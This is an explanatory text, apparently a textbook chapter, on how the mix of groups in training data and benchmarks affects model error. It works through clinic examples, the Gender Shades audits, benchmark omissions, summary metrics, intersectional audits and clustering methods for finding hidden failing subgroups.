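The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because other groups' examples play no part. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model correctly accounts for this, σ is zero, and only the total number of examples matters. Most shared models fall between these two cases. For example, in a linear model whose groups differ only by a fixed amount, data from all groups help estimate the shared weights, but only a group's own data help estimate its fixed amount.

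Suppose the clinic has 10,000 training records from two groups, with σ = τ = 1, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both. The second term is then 1 percentage point and the third is 5 points, whatever the mix of groups. If the smaller group has 500 records, its first term is 1/√500, or 4.5 points, so its total error is 10.5%. The table shows what happens as its allocation (its share of the training set) increases. The last column assumes that the group makes up 5% of the clinic's patients.

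| Records from larger group | Records from smaller group | Error in larger group | Error in smaller group | Error over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | 7.0% | 10.5% | 7.20% |
| 8,800 | 1,200 | 7.1% | 8.9% | 7.16% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.17% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.41% |

Going from 500 to 2,000 records lowers the smaller group's error by 2.2 points and raises the larger group's by 0.1. The 1,500 records affect error much more in a group that has few.

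The first row matches the patient population, but error over all patients is lowest when about 12% of records come from the smaller group, more than twice its share of patients. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that, when groups differ only in size, the allocation that minimises overall error gives every group of average size or smaller at least its population share. Developers therefore can't assume that a low average error requires neglecting a minority. An equal split gives the smaller group its lowest error in the table, but the average error is higher than with the 12% allocation.

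### Experiments on allocation and reweighting

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets: book reviews, online-course records, census records, photos of skin lesions, and photos of animals and vehicles. They kept the training set the same size while varying the share drawn from one of two groups from 0% to 100%.

Changing a group's share of the training data within the middle of the range hardly affected overall error, but it could change each group's error considerably. On the two image tasks, overall error rose sharply when one group was nearly absent from the training data. For skin lesions, this happened when less than 20% of the training images came from patients aged 55 and over.

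Developers who cannot collect more data can make the scarce examples count for more during training. Importance weighting weights each example by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training set. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to minimise its error on the group where that error is highest. Both methods helped most when a group had very few examples, but neither helped as much as a good mix of data. Importance weighting had little effect on the course and census records, and it made results worse on the book reviews.

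Reweighting is limited because it adds no information. If 500 patient records each count four times, they have the influence of 2,000 records, but they still describe only 500 patients, and anything unusual about those patients also counts four times.

The formula fitted the broad trends in these experiments, but its constants were hard to estimate precisely. In one test, the researchers fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the genre mix for a larger training set. On average, the resulting mix gave a lower worst-group error than an equal split or a split by population share. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how scarcity affects error than for setting a precise quota.

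Extra training data can make a model worse. One set of skin-lesion images came from several studies, the largest of which contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out removed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, yet the model's probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one in the other studies rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

### When balance makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found many groups whose share of the training data hardly mattered. They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they trained a starting model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 11 sets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for many pairs of groups, defined for instance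 by sex, age, X-ray angle or image source.

On the three real-world datasets, straight lines fitted to each group's accuracy against its share of the training data had slopes from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy is 14 points higher at a share of 100% than at 0. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none of them during fine-tuning.

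The groups that benefited most were not consistently those that were scarcest at the start or those for which the model worked worst. Scarcity in the starting data was not significantly correlated with the benefit in any of the three real-world datasets. Initial accuracy was correlated with the benefit for the X-rays and the comments, but not for the skin lesions.

These slopes probably understate how much a group's data matter in general, because the starting model had already seen every group and, in the basic set-up, the researchers retrained only its last layer. When they retrained the whole model or started from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large by one measure. The slope was also about twice as steep near 0% and 100% as over the full range, so a group's first few examples tended to matter most.

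### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues explain the differences by how the model represents each group. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's latent representation, and its last layer computes the answer from that list. If ill patients have similar lists whatever their age, and healthy patients do too, what the last layer learns from younger patients also works for older ones, so the mix of ages in the training data hardly matters. If the lists differ by age, the layer needs examples from both age groups. The latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the training data, called its allocation, matters more the further apart the groups' representations are.

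They measured separation among examples with the same label by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. In one experiment, a model had to tell even digits from odd ones, and the researchers coloured some digits red and others green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and changing the mix of colours had almost no effect. Digits below 5 and digits from 5 up were about twice as far apart as the two colours, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share of the training data fell.

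The researchers also offer a theorem for two groups and a yes-or-no task. It compares two models that share the same representations but have last layers trained on different mixes of the groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group:

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

For example, if ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than five points.

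The bound holds for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases and on non-cases, which the experiments use. For ordinary accuracy, the disease must also be equally common in both groups. Suppose that 10% of group A and 60% of group B are ill, and that the representations are useless and identical for everyone, so ε is 0. A last layer trained only on A will predict that everyone is healthy, and one trained only on B will predict that everyone is ill. Replacing the first layer with the second lowers accuracy in A from 90% to 10%. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls from 65% to 35%, a much smaller drop.

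Even with that condition, the theorem shows only that the mix matters little when groups are close together. The evidence for the rest of the hypothesis, that the mix matters when groups are far apart, is experimental. Separation was correlated with the effect of allocation in all three real-world datasets, including when the researchers retrained the whole model. They also trained a model to keep groups closer together, which reduced the distance by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This suggests that separation is a cause, but the original effect was so small that the test is weak.

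The hypothesis also made useful predictions for two large radiology models. Both separated images by scan type and viewing angle more than by age, ethnicity or sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by scan type or angle raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. Developers could measure separation before deciding which data to collect, although the estimates are unreliable for small groups. The tests also used coarse groups, so a finding that the mix of white and non-white patients doesn't matter is little evidence about any particular ethnic group.

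### Sex balance in medical images

Earlier experiments on sex balance seemed to conflict. Larrazabal and colleagues reported in 2020 that chest X-ray classifiers did worse on whichever sex was under-represented in their training data. But Alloula and colleagues report that Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025) found cases in which performance on images of women stayed the same or even fell as the share of women in the training data rose. Weng's team studied chest X-rays, and Čevora's studied scans of abdominal organs.

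Alloula and colleagues found that the effect of training on more patients of the same sex as the test patient varied with the task and the training method. When they retrained the whole model, raising the share of same-sex patients in the training data from none to all increased balanced accuracy by 0.4 points for chest X-rays and 5.8 points for skin lesions. When they retrained only the last layer, the gains were 0.1 and 0.4 points. A developer who finds that sex balance is unimportant for one model therefore can't assume the same for another, even for the same kind of image.

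### Languages on the web

Developers of large models take much of their training data from the web, where some languages are much more common than others. Wang and colleagues report language shares for 100 billion image-text pairs that they collected without filtering by language.

| Language of the web page | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| English | 35.4% |
| Japanese | 8.8% |
| Hindi | 0.27% |
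| Bengali | 0.11% |
| Swahili | 0.05% |
| Telugu | 0.04% |
| Maori | 0.001% |

The data contain about 130 English image-text pairs for every Hindi pair, although Hindi is among the world's most widely spoken languages. The language mix in the text used to train a chatbot may differ.

A small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples. Telugu makes up 0.04% of 100 billion pairs, which is tens of millions of examples, while Maori has about a million. When Wang and colleagues increased the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, their models improved more in seven scarce languages than in widely used ones, even though every language kept the same share. Rolf and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern, because the error that depends on a group's own examples is largest where those examples are few.

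The researchers also raised each of the seven languages to 1% of the training mix by showing the model their examples more often. This made the model clearly better at matching images to text in those languages and slightly worse in the others. Repeating examples is a form of reweighting, so it cannot add words or subjects missing from the original examples.

Filtering can make the imbalance worse. Developers often use an existing model to discard image-text pairs in which the text seems to describe the image badly. Wang and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered English pairs and another on 5 billion English pairs that passed such a filter. The model trained on filtered pairs did better on standard Western benchmarks but worse on tests of cultural diversity.

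The choice of languages also affects which places appear in a model's training data. In one of the collections that Basu and colleagues studied, South America made up 26.4% of the locations in Spanish captions but 1.8% of those in English captions. Developers who keep only English captions therefore lose many pictures of South America along with the Spanish text, and similar losses may contribute to gaps in language models' knowledge of some regions.

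## Evaluation bias: tests that hide a group's failures

Developers often take a model's training and test records from the same dataset. A group that is scarce in training is then also scarce in the test, and the model's failures on that group barely affect the score.

An aggregate score is the sum of each group's score multiplied by that group's share of the test set:

aggregate score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

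Here s is a group's score and w is its share. For sensitivity, w is the group's share of the true cases, not of all patients. In the clinic's first test, older patients made up 20% of the true cases, so the overall sensitivity was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

Suppose the clinic now has to choose between two models, and its patients belong to two groups, A and B.

| Share of cases found | Model 1 | Model 2 |
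|---|---|---|
| Group A | 92% | 90% |
| Group B | 74% | 88% |
| Benchmark with 5% of its cases from B | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Clinic with 20% of its cases from B | 88.4% | 89.6% |

The clinic would choose model 1 based on the benchmark. Out of 1,000 ill patients, model 1 would miss 116, including 52 in group B, while model 2 would miss 104, including 24 in group B. Model 1 is 2 percentage points better in A and 14 worse in B, so the models tie when 2(1 − w) = 14w, where w is B's share of the cases, which gives w = 12.5%. Model 1 does better overall only when B's share is below that.

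A biased test affects which models people build and choose, even though it doesn't change the model being tested. Suresh and Guttag point out that an unrepresentative benchmark encourages developers to make models that work well for only part of the population. They add that the problem gets worse as more people use the same benchmark to compare models.

### Gender Shades

The best-known study of this problem, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified the person in a photo as male or female.

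"Gender Shades" first examined two existing face benchmarks: IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures meant to be geographically diverse, and Adience, which has 2,284 people. The study labelled one photo of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

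Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women members and together cover a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

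The table gives the services' error rates in April and May 2017. The last row, calculated from the four group rates, shows what the overall error would have been with the groups in the same proportions as in IJB-A.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
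| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with IJB-A's group shares | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of each service's errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Face++ had its lowest error rate of the four groups on darker-skinned men, so nearly all of its errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

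A benchmark like IJB-A would have hidden most of this, because an error rate of 35% in a group that makes up 4.4% of the test set adds only 1.5 points to the overall error. The last row of the table probably understates the errors these services would have made on IJB-A's actual photos, which vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits.

Suresh and Guttag use this case as their main example of evaluation bias, and say the benchmarks show why people considered such services fit for use. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because none of the three companies had published results on existing gender-classification benchmarks. The companies hadn't described their training data either. The errors are usually explained by too few darker-skinned women in that data, but this is also an inference.

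Differences in the photos could also explain the gap. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set came from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who had photos of consistent quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. They found the same pattern: error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 24% to 36%, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. This subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so some of its rates are rough, but photo quality can't explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, since it may go together with facial features or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

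### The second audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service had an error rate of 8.7% overall and 31.4% for darker-skinned women, while the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, had rates of 6.6% and 22.5%. These results are closer to the three original companies' results before the first audit than after it, which suggests that being named publicly got those three to act. But there are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much they had improved over the same period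 without being named.

The new versions' results also come from the same 1,270 portraits as the old ones. The companies did not have the benchmark, but its published description was detailed enough for them to rebuild it, so they may have tuned their services to similar faces. Later face datasets and official face-recognition tests cover more people and other tasks.

### Who and what a benchmark includes

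The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks for language models, where the groups are often kinds of question. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to their own question. The models' ranking varied by topic. About 30% of the questions were about programming, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what programmers need. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of these, even though the two answers often hardly differed.

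Benchmarks with the same purpose can have very different contents. For example, people use both Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to measure general ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and by the skill they require. Humanities and social science made up about a quarter of the questions from Chatbot Arena but more than half of those in MMLU.

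The researchers then tested 15 models on a sample of the questions. In English, 29.5% of the pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in science and in "art and sports". Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because many models were nearly tied. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.2 points, but the typical difference within a subject was 4.7 points. Two models with similar averages can therefore differ noticeably on the subject a buyer cares about. When the researchers put together a test for a legal chatbot, the best model was not the one that led on a general mix of subjects. The leading model can also change between languages.

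### What a benchmark leaves out

If a benchmark includes some cases from every group, a tester can recalculate the score by weighting each group's results by its share of the population the model will be used on. This isn't possible for a group that the benchmark leaves out. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks, comparing each where possible with the larger collection its makers had drawn on. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. Li could not get the data to compare the other three. Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

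The units in this audit were search topics, knowledge-base entries, user-product pairs and the like, not demographic groups, so the audit doesn't show that these benchmarks leave out particular kinds of people. But the benchmarks' rules for what to include could easily have that effect. Makers of recommendation benchmarks typically keep only users and products with enough recorded interactions, which removes everyone who rarely uses the service.

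The percentages are also not comparable between benchmarks. The highest, 99.97%, is for pairs of users and books, and a benchmark that keeps a tenth of the users and a tenth of the books keeps only a hundredth of the pairs.

Li gives a rule for how much an omission would have to matter before it changed a ranking. Let Δ be the leading model's lead on the benchmark, W the share of the target population that the benchmark leaves out, and c the amount by which the lead shrinks between the included part and the excluded part. Then:

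lead in the whole target population = Δ − W × c

The order reverses if c is larger than the break-even value, c* = |Δ|/W.

Suppose the clinic's benchmark had contained only group A, where model 1 leads by 2 points. If 20% of the clinic's cases are from group B, c* is 2/0.2 = 10 points. Model 1 trails by 14 points in B, a drop of 16 points from its lead in A. This drop exceeds c*, so the overall order reverses. If only 5% of the cases were from B, c* would be 40 points, and model 1 would still be better overall.

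A tester can calculate c* without any data on the excluded group, so it is a useful first check. A c* of 40 points is fairly reassuring, unlike a c* of 3 points. But the tester can only find c itself by testing both models on the excluded group. If a benchmark leaves out more than half of the target population, even the largest possible lead can't guarantee that the models would stay in the same order across the whole population.

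Li measured c for one benchmark, WN18RR, which tests whether models can predict missing links between word meanings. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words, but leaves out 63% of the relevant meanings. Li trained five models on the wider database, added a simple baseline that favours common answers, and gave all six the same test questions twice, first with candidate answers only from the benchmark and then with the excluded meanings added. The score was the average share of wrong candidates that a model ranked below the right answer.

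Only one of the 15 pairs of models clearly reversed. DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the benchmark's candidates, but ConvE led by 0.0104 when all candidates were included. A shift of more than 0.0057/0.634 = 0.0090 was enough to reverse the lead, and the actual shift was 0.0253.

Even this reversal was fragile. The excluded meanings tend to have fewer recorded links than the included ones. When Li reweighted them to match the included meanings in number of links, DistMult was slightly ahead again, though by too little to be sure of. With another common ranking score, DistMult led both times. Li also made no correction for testing 15 pairs, which makes it more likely that one would reverse by luck. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that omissions often change rankings, although it covers only one benchmark, which has nothing to do with groups of people.

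Some benchmarks leave out questions that models find easy, which can put particular models at a disadvantage. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. When exactly four of the other seven models are right, the question is removed only if the eighth model is also right. A model's own answer can therefore never raise its score through the filtering, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Li simulated this rule with random panels on MMLU questions and found that taking part lowered a model's score by 6.5 points on average with eight models on the panel, and by 1.0 point with 64.

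### Averages and worst-group scores

Testers can combine group results into one number in several ways. The average over cases weights every case equally, the average over groups weights every group equally, and the worst-group score is the model's score on the group where it does worst. The table shows all three for the clinic's two models.

| Summary score | Model 1 | Model 2 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
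| Average over cases, with 5% from B | 91.1% | 89.9% | Failures in small groups |
| Average over groups | 83% | 89% | The sizes of the groups, and failures that successes elsewhere offset |
| Worst-group score | 74% | 88% | Every result except the lowest |

The average over cases is the right number for predicting how many cases the clinic will miss in total if the test has the same mix of patients as the clinic, but it mostly reflects the largest groups. When the cases fall into several subtypes, a tester can check this with a procedure from *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026). The tester scores the same model on the full test set, on the non-cases plus only the largest subtype, and on the non-cases plus only the smallest. Repeating this across many datasets shows which subtype's score the full score follows more closely.

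Averaging over groups gives small groups the same weight as large ones, but the result depends on how the tester defines the groups. If the clinic split group A into two age bands and model 1 found 92% of cases in both, its average would rise from 83% to 86%, although nothing had changed for any patient. The average can also hide a worse result for one group, since a model that found 98% of cases in A and only 68% in B would still average 83%.

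A failure in any group the tester has defined will show up in the worst-group score. But a model that found 74% of cases in both groups would tie with model 1 on this score, despite missing far more patients in A. The score also tends to be too low when groups are small. Suppose there are ten groups with 20 cases each, and the model's true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. In about three tests out of four, at least one group will score 80% or lower by chance.

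The effect of how cases are weighted varies. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge how urgently a patient needs care. Giving equal weight to each of the four levels of urgency, rather than to each case, left the top and bottom models in place but moved others by up to three places. Leaving out one source of cases moved a model by five places. The paper notes that pooled accuracy describes the benchmark's mix of cases, not the patients a real service would see.

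Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number, called harmony, next to the average. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Sort the benchmark's questions into groups and measure the model's score on each. They form the groups automatically, by putting together questions to which the model responds in a similar way.
2. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the questions multiplied by a factor that falls as the group's score moves away from the overall average.
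3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and measure how evenly they are spread, from 0 (all on one group) to 1 (equal).

Researchers measured harmony for 36 models on 19 benchmarks, then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low harmony, such as PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research, but stayed fairly stable on those with high harmony. Low harmony is therefore a warning that average accuracy depends on the mix of questions.

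High harmony is less informative about gaps between groups. If a test has two groups of equal size, their scores are equally far from the average, so their weights are equal and harmony is 1, however large the gap is. Model 1, with 92% in A and 74% in B, would get a perfect harmony score on a balanced test, so a clinic would still need the two group results.

### When the metric hides the gap

Even a balanced test can miss a gap between groups if the metric is insensitive to it. The AUROC, a common metric for medical models, is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. It was 91% for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. The AUROC ignores the threshold for flagging patients.

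Suppose the clinic tests a model on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients from each of two groups, A and B, and the model scores every patient in group B 0.2 lower than a comparable patient in group A.

| Risk score | Ill, group A | Healthy, group A | Ill, group B | Healthy, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
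| 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The AUROC is 96.5% in both groups, because subtracting the same amount from every score in a group doesn't change their order. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model finds 90% of the ill patients in group A and only 60% in group B. It also wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in A and none in B.

Real models show this pattern. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared groups across 133 models that classify diseases from medical images, with one threshold for all patients. Among the chest X-ray models, race groups within a hospital did not differ significantly in AUROC but did differ in false positive rate, so a tester who compared only AUROCs would have reported no racial gap. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as in the example.

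*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) measures sensitivity at a false positive rate of 5%, first with a separate threshold for each group and then with one threshold for everyone. A gap between groups that appears only with the shared threshold comes from where that threshold falls in each group's scores. If the gap remains with separate thresholds, the model is worse at telling ill from healthy patients in one group.

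Leaving out uncertain answers can also hide a gap. After the first Gender Shades audit, IBM tested a new version of its system on a replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The second audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which the system's confidence was above 99%, while the auditors counted every face that the system classified. The first audit had found that IBM's system was least confident about darker-skinned women, so the 99% rule probably excluded more of them than of any other group.

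## Choosing which groups to test

A tester can report results only for groups that someone has defined, and the clinic could divide its patients in countless ways. As Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, the people a model gets wrong are a group, so any imperfect model fails some group completely. Testers therefore need a reason for each group they choose. They should also choose most groups before seeing any results, because a group picked for its bad score may have scored badly by chance.

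### Groups to name in advance

The clinic could start with groups that meet at least one of these conditions:

- *The same input may call for a different output.* Normal blood values shift with age and in pregnancy, so older patients and pregnant patients belong on the list.
- *The training data hold few examples.* Recent immigrants, for instance, may have short medical records or none.
- *Errors do more harm.* A missed case matters more for someone who will deteriorate quickly or is unlikely to get a second test. Barocas and colleagues note that many evaluations focus on groups that are already disadvantaged, because a gap there may compound existing injustice.

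Developers rarely know enough to draw up this list alone. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives 29 recommendations developed through several rounds of voting by patients, doctors, regulators and researchers. It advises testers to identify groups using published evidence, experts in the model's intended use, and people with relevant lived experience. A geriatrician might tell the clinic that the disease looks different in old age. Patients who need an interpreter might say that doctors write down less of what they report.

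The project began with funding to study bias related to race and ethnicity, but its members decided against a fixed list of attributes because the relevant ones vary by place. Caste, for example, affects health in some countries and is irrelevant in others. After testing the groups named in advance, testers should also look for gaps in other groups.

Some groups should be defined by technical factors, such as the device, the hospital or the recording conditions. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity differed more by the direction of the X-ray beam than by sex. It was 48% for men and 46% for women, but 59% when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart's outline.

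Technical conditions can also create or hide a gap between groups. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government test in which face-recognition systems failed to match photos of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people, possibly because the time between the two photos differed between groups. They also note that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test only in good light would miss that gap.

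### Combinations of attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a gap completely. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of lighter-skinned men, 20% of darker-skinned women and nobody else, and the four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 10% for men, for women, for lighter-skinned people and for darker-skinned people, so testing by gender alone or skin tone alone would show no gap.

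| Error rate | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Women | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model can have a 10% error rate for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people, yet have very different error rates for combinations of these groups, such as darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Errors seldom cancel out exactly by accident, but partial cancellation is enough to make a large gap look small.

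Kearns and colleagues found similar problems after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 follow-up in which models adjusted with common fairness methods often passed checks on single attributes but still showed substantial gaps for combined groups. Even if a developer says a model is fair by sex and by race, the combinations therefore still need to be tested.

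The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 cells. If the clinic's 1,000 test patients were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 21 people, two of whom would have the disease. Splitting the results by three hospitals as well would make 144. Most of these cells are too small to give a reliable result, so the clinic has to pick a few combinations, ideally ones with several reasons for concern. If the disease looks different in old age and the training data include few women, older women would be an obvious choice.

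### Auditing many overlapping groups

Software can check many more groups than a person could list. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups that can be defined by requiring some of *d* yes-or-no attributes, so 18 attributes give 262,144 groups. The groups overlap. For example, an older woman belongs to "women", "older people" and "older women".

The audit measures a violation by multiplying a group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A 20-point gap in a group that makes up 5% of patients counts as 1 point, the same as a 2-point gap in half the patients. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit, but a model can pass while failing a small group badly.

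Their main theoretical result is that finding such a violation is computationally equivalent to a known learning problem, weak agnostic learning. The task there is to find a simple rule that predicts a label better than guessing, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. The clinic could use this connection to look for gaps in the false positive rate:

1. Take the patients without the disease and mark the ones the model wrongly flagged.
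2. Train a second, simple model to predict these marks from attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity.
3. If it finds a rule that works, such as "women over 65 who were born abroad", the patients who fit the rule are a group with an unusual false positive rate.

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so no fast method is likely to find every violation in every dataset. But ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in theory, and they can do the same for audits. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit and train models on crime data with 18 protected attributes. Such a search can show that a gap exists, but finding nothing doesn't prove that there is none.

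Other tools search for the worst-off group directly. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) presents one such tool and tests it on constructed data that look fair when race and age are checked separately. The tool found the one disadvantaged combination of race and age, with a gap of 11.1%.

### Searching for groups nobody named

These audits still depend on recorded attributes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a test can miss when the important difference is not recorded. The paper examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the cases it missed noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

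The model's AUROC was 94% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 77% for those without. The overall figure was still 87% because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The model had probably learned to recognise the drain, so it worked worse for untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

Reading through errors works only if the reader spots the pattern. Alternatively, an expert can list subtypes of the disease beforehand and label the test cases by subtype. This revealed that a hip-fracture model with 98% overall sensitivity found only 90% of subtle fractures. However, this approach takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal poor performance on a subtype the expert didn't think of.

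Clustering algorithms, which sort similar cases together, can help with both problems. A typical search has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled cases and save its latent representation of each one.
2. Sort the cases into clusters with similar representations.
3. Measure the error rate in each cluster, and have someone who knows the field work out what the cases in the worst clusters have in common.
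4. Assign fresh cases to the same clusters and measure the error rates again.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with k-means, a simple clustering method. For collapsed lungs, a drain was visible in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, which would have given a radiologist a strong hint. The method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. Metal implants strongly affected that model's results, but they appeared in similar shares of the two clusters (29% and 26%).

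Newer methods do better than k-means. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *CB-SLICE*, using four image datasets with known failing groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each failing group, they took the best-matching cluster and measured what share of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. On ordinary neural networks, k-means averaged 5% to 20%. Domino, which takes the model's errors into account when forming clusters, averaged 44% to 75%.

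Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 100%, but it needs a model that first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then bases its answer on them. Someone also has to supply the concepts. A cluster's ten most typical images can also misrepresent the whole cluster. On the bird photos, about half of Domino's ten most typical images came from the failing group, but only 5% of all images in the matched clusters did.

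Searching the model's own representation may miss technical failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so the representation may retain little information about how an image was taken. Adding features from a second model is one way around this. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of Domino that combined the heart model's predictions with features from CLIP, a general image model. They formed 15 clusters on one set of about 22,000 X-rays and measured the results on another set of the same size.

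| Cluster | What its images tend to share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 87% | 47% | 6% |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index (BMI) | 89% | 10% | 5% |
| A14 | Support devices, such as tubes | 91% | 15% | 2% |
| A11 | Low predicted risks | 90% | 17% | 3% |
| A5 | High predicted risks | 61% | 98% | 98% |

In three of these clusters, the model was more accurate than average yet detected fewer than 20% of the enlarged hearts. In the recorded groups tested, such as age bands, races and viewing angles, it detected between 39% and 60% of them, depending on the group.

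Part of this contrast comes from the method. If a tester grouped patients only by the model's prediction, sensitivity would be 0% among those predicted negative and 100% among those predicted positive, however good the model was. Bissoto and colleagues clustered the images partly by the model's predictions, which probably widened the differences in sensitivity. Only one cluster, A5, differed significantly from the remaining images in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

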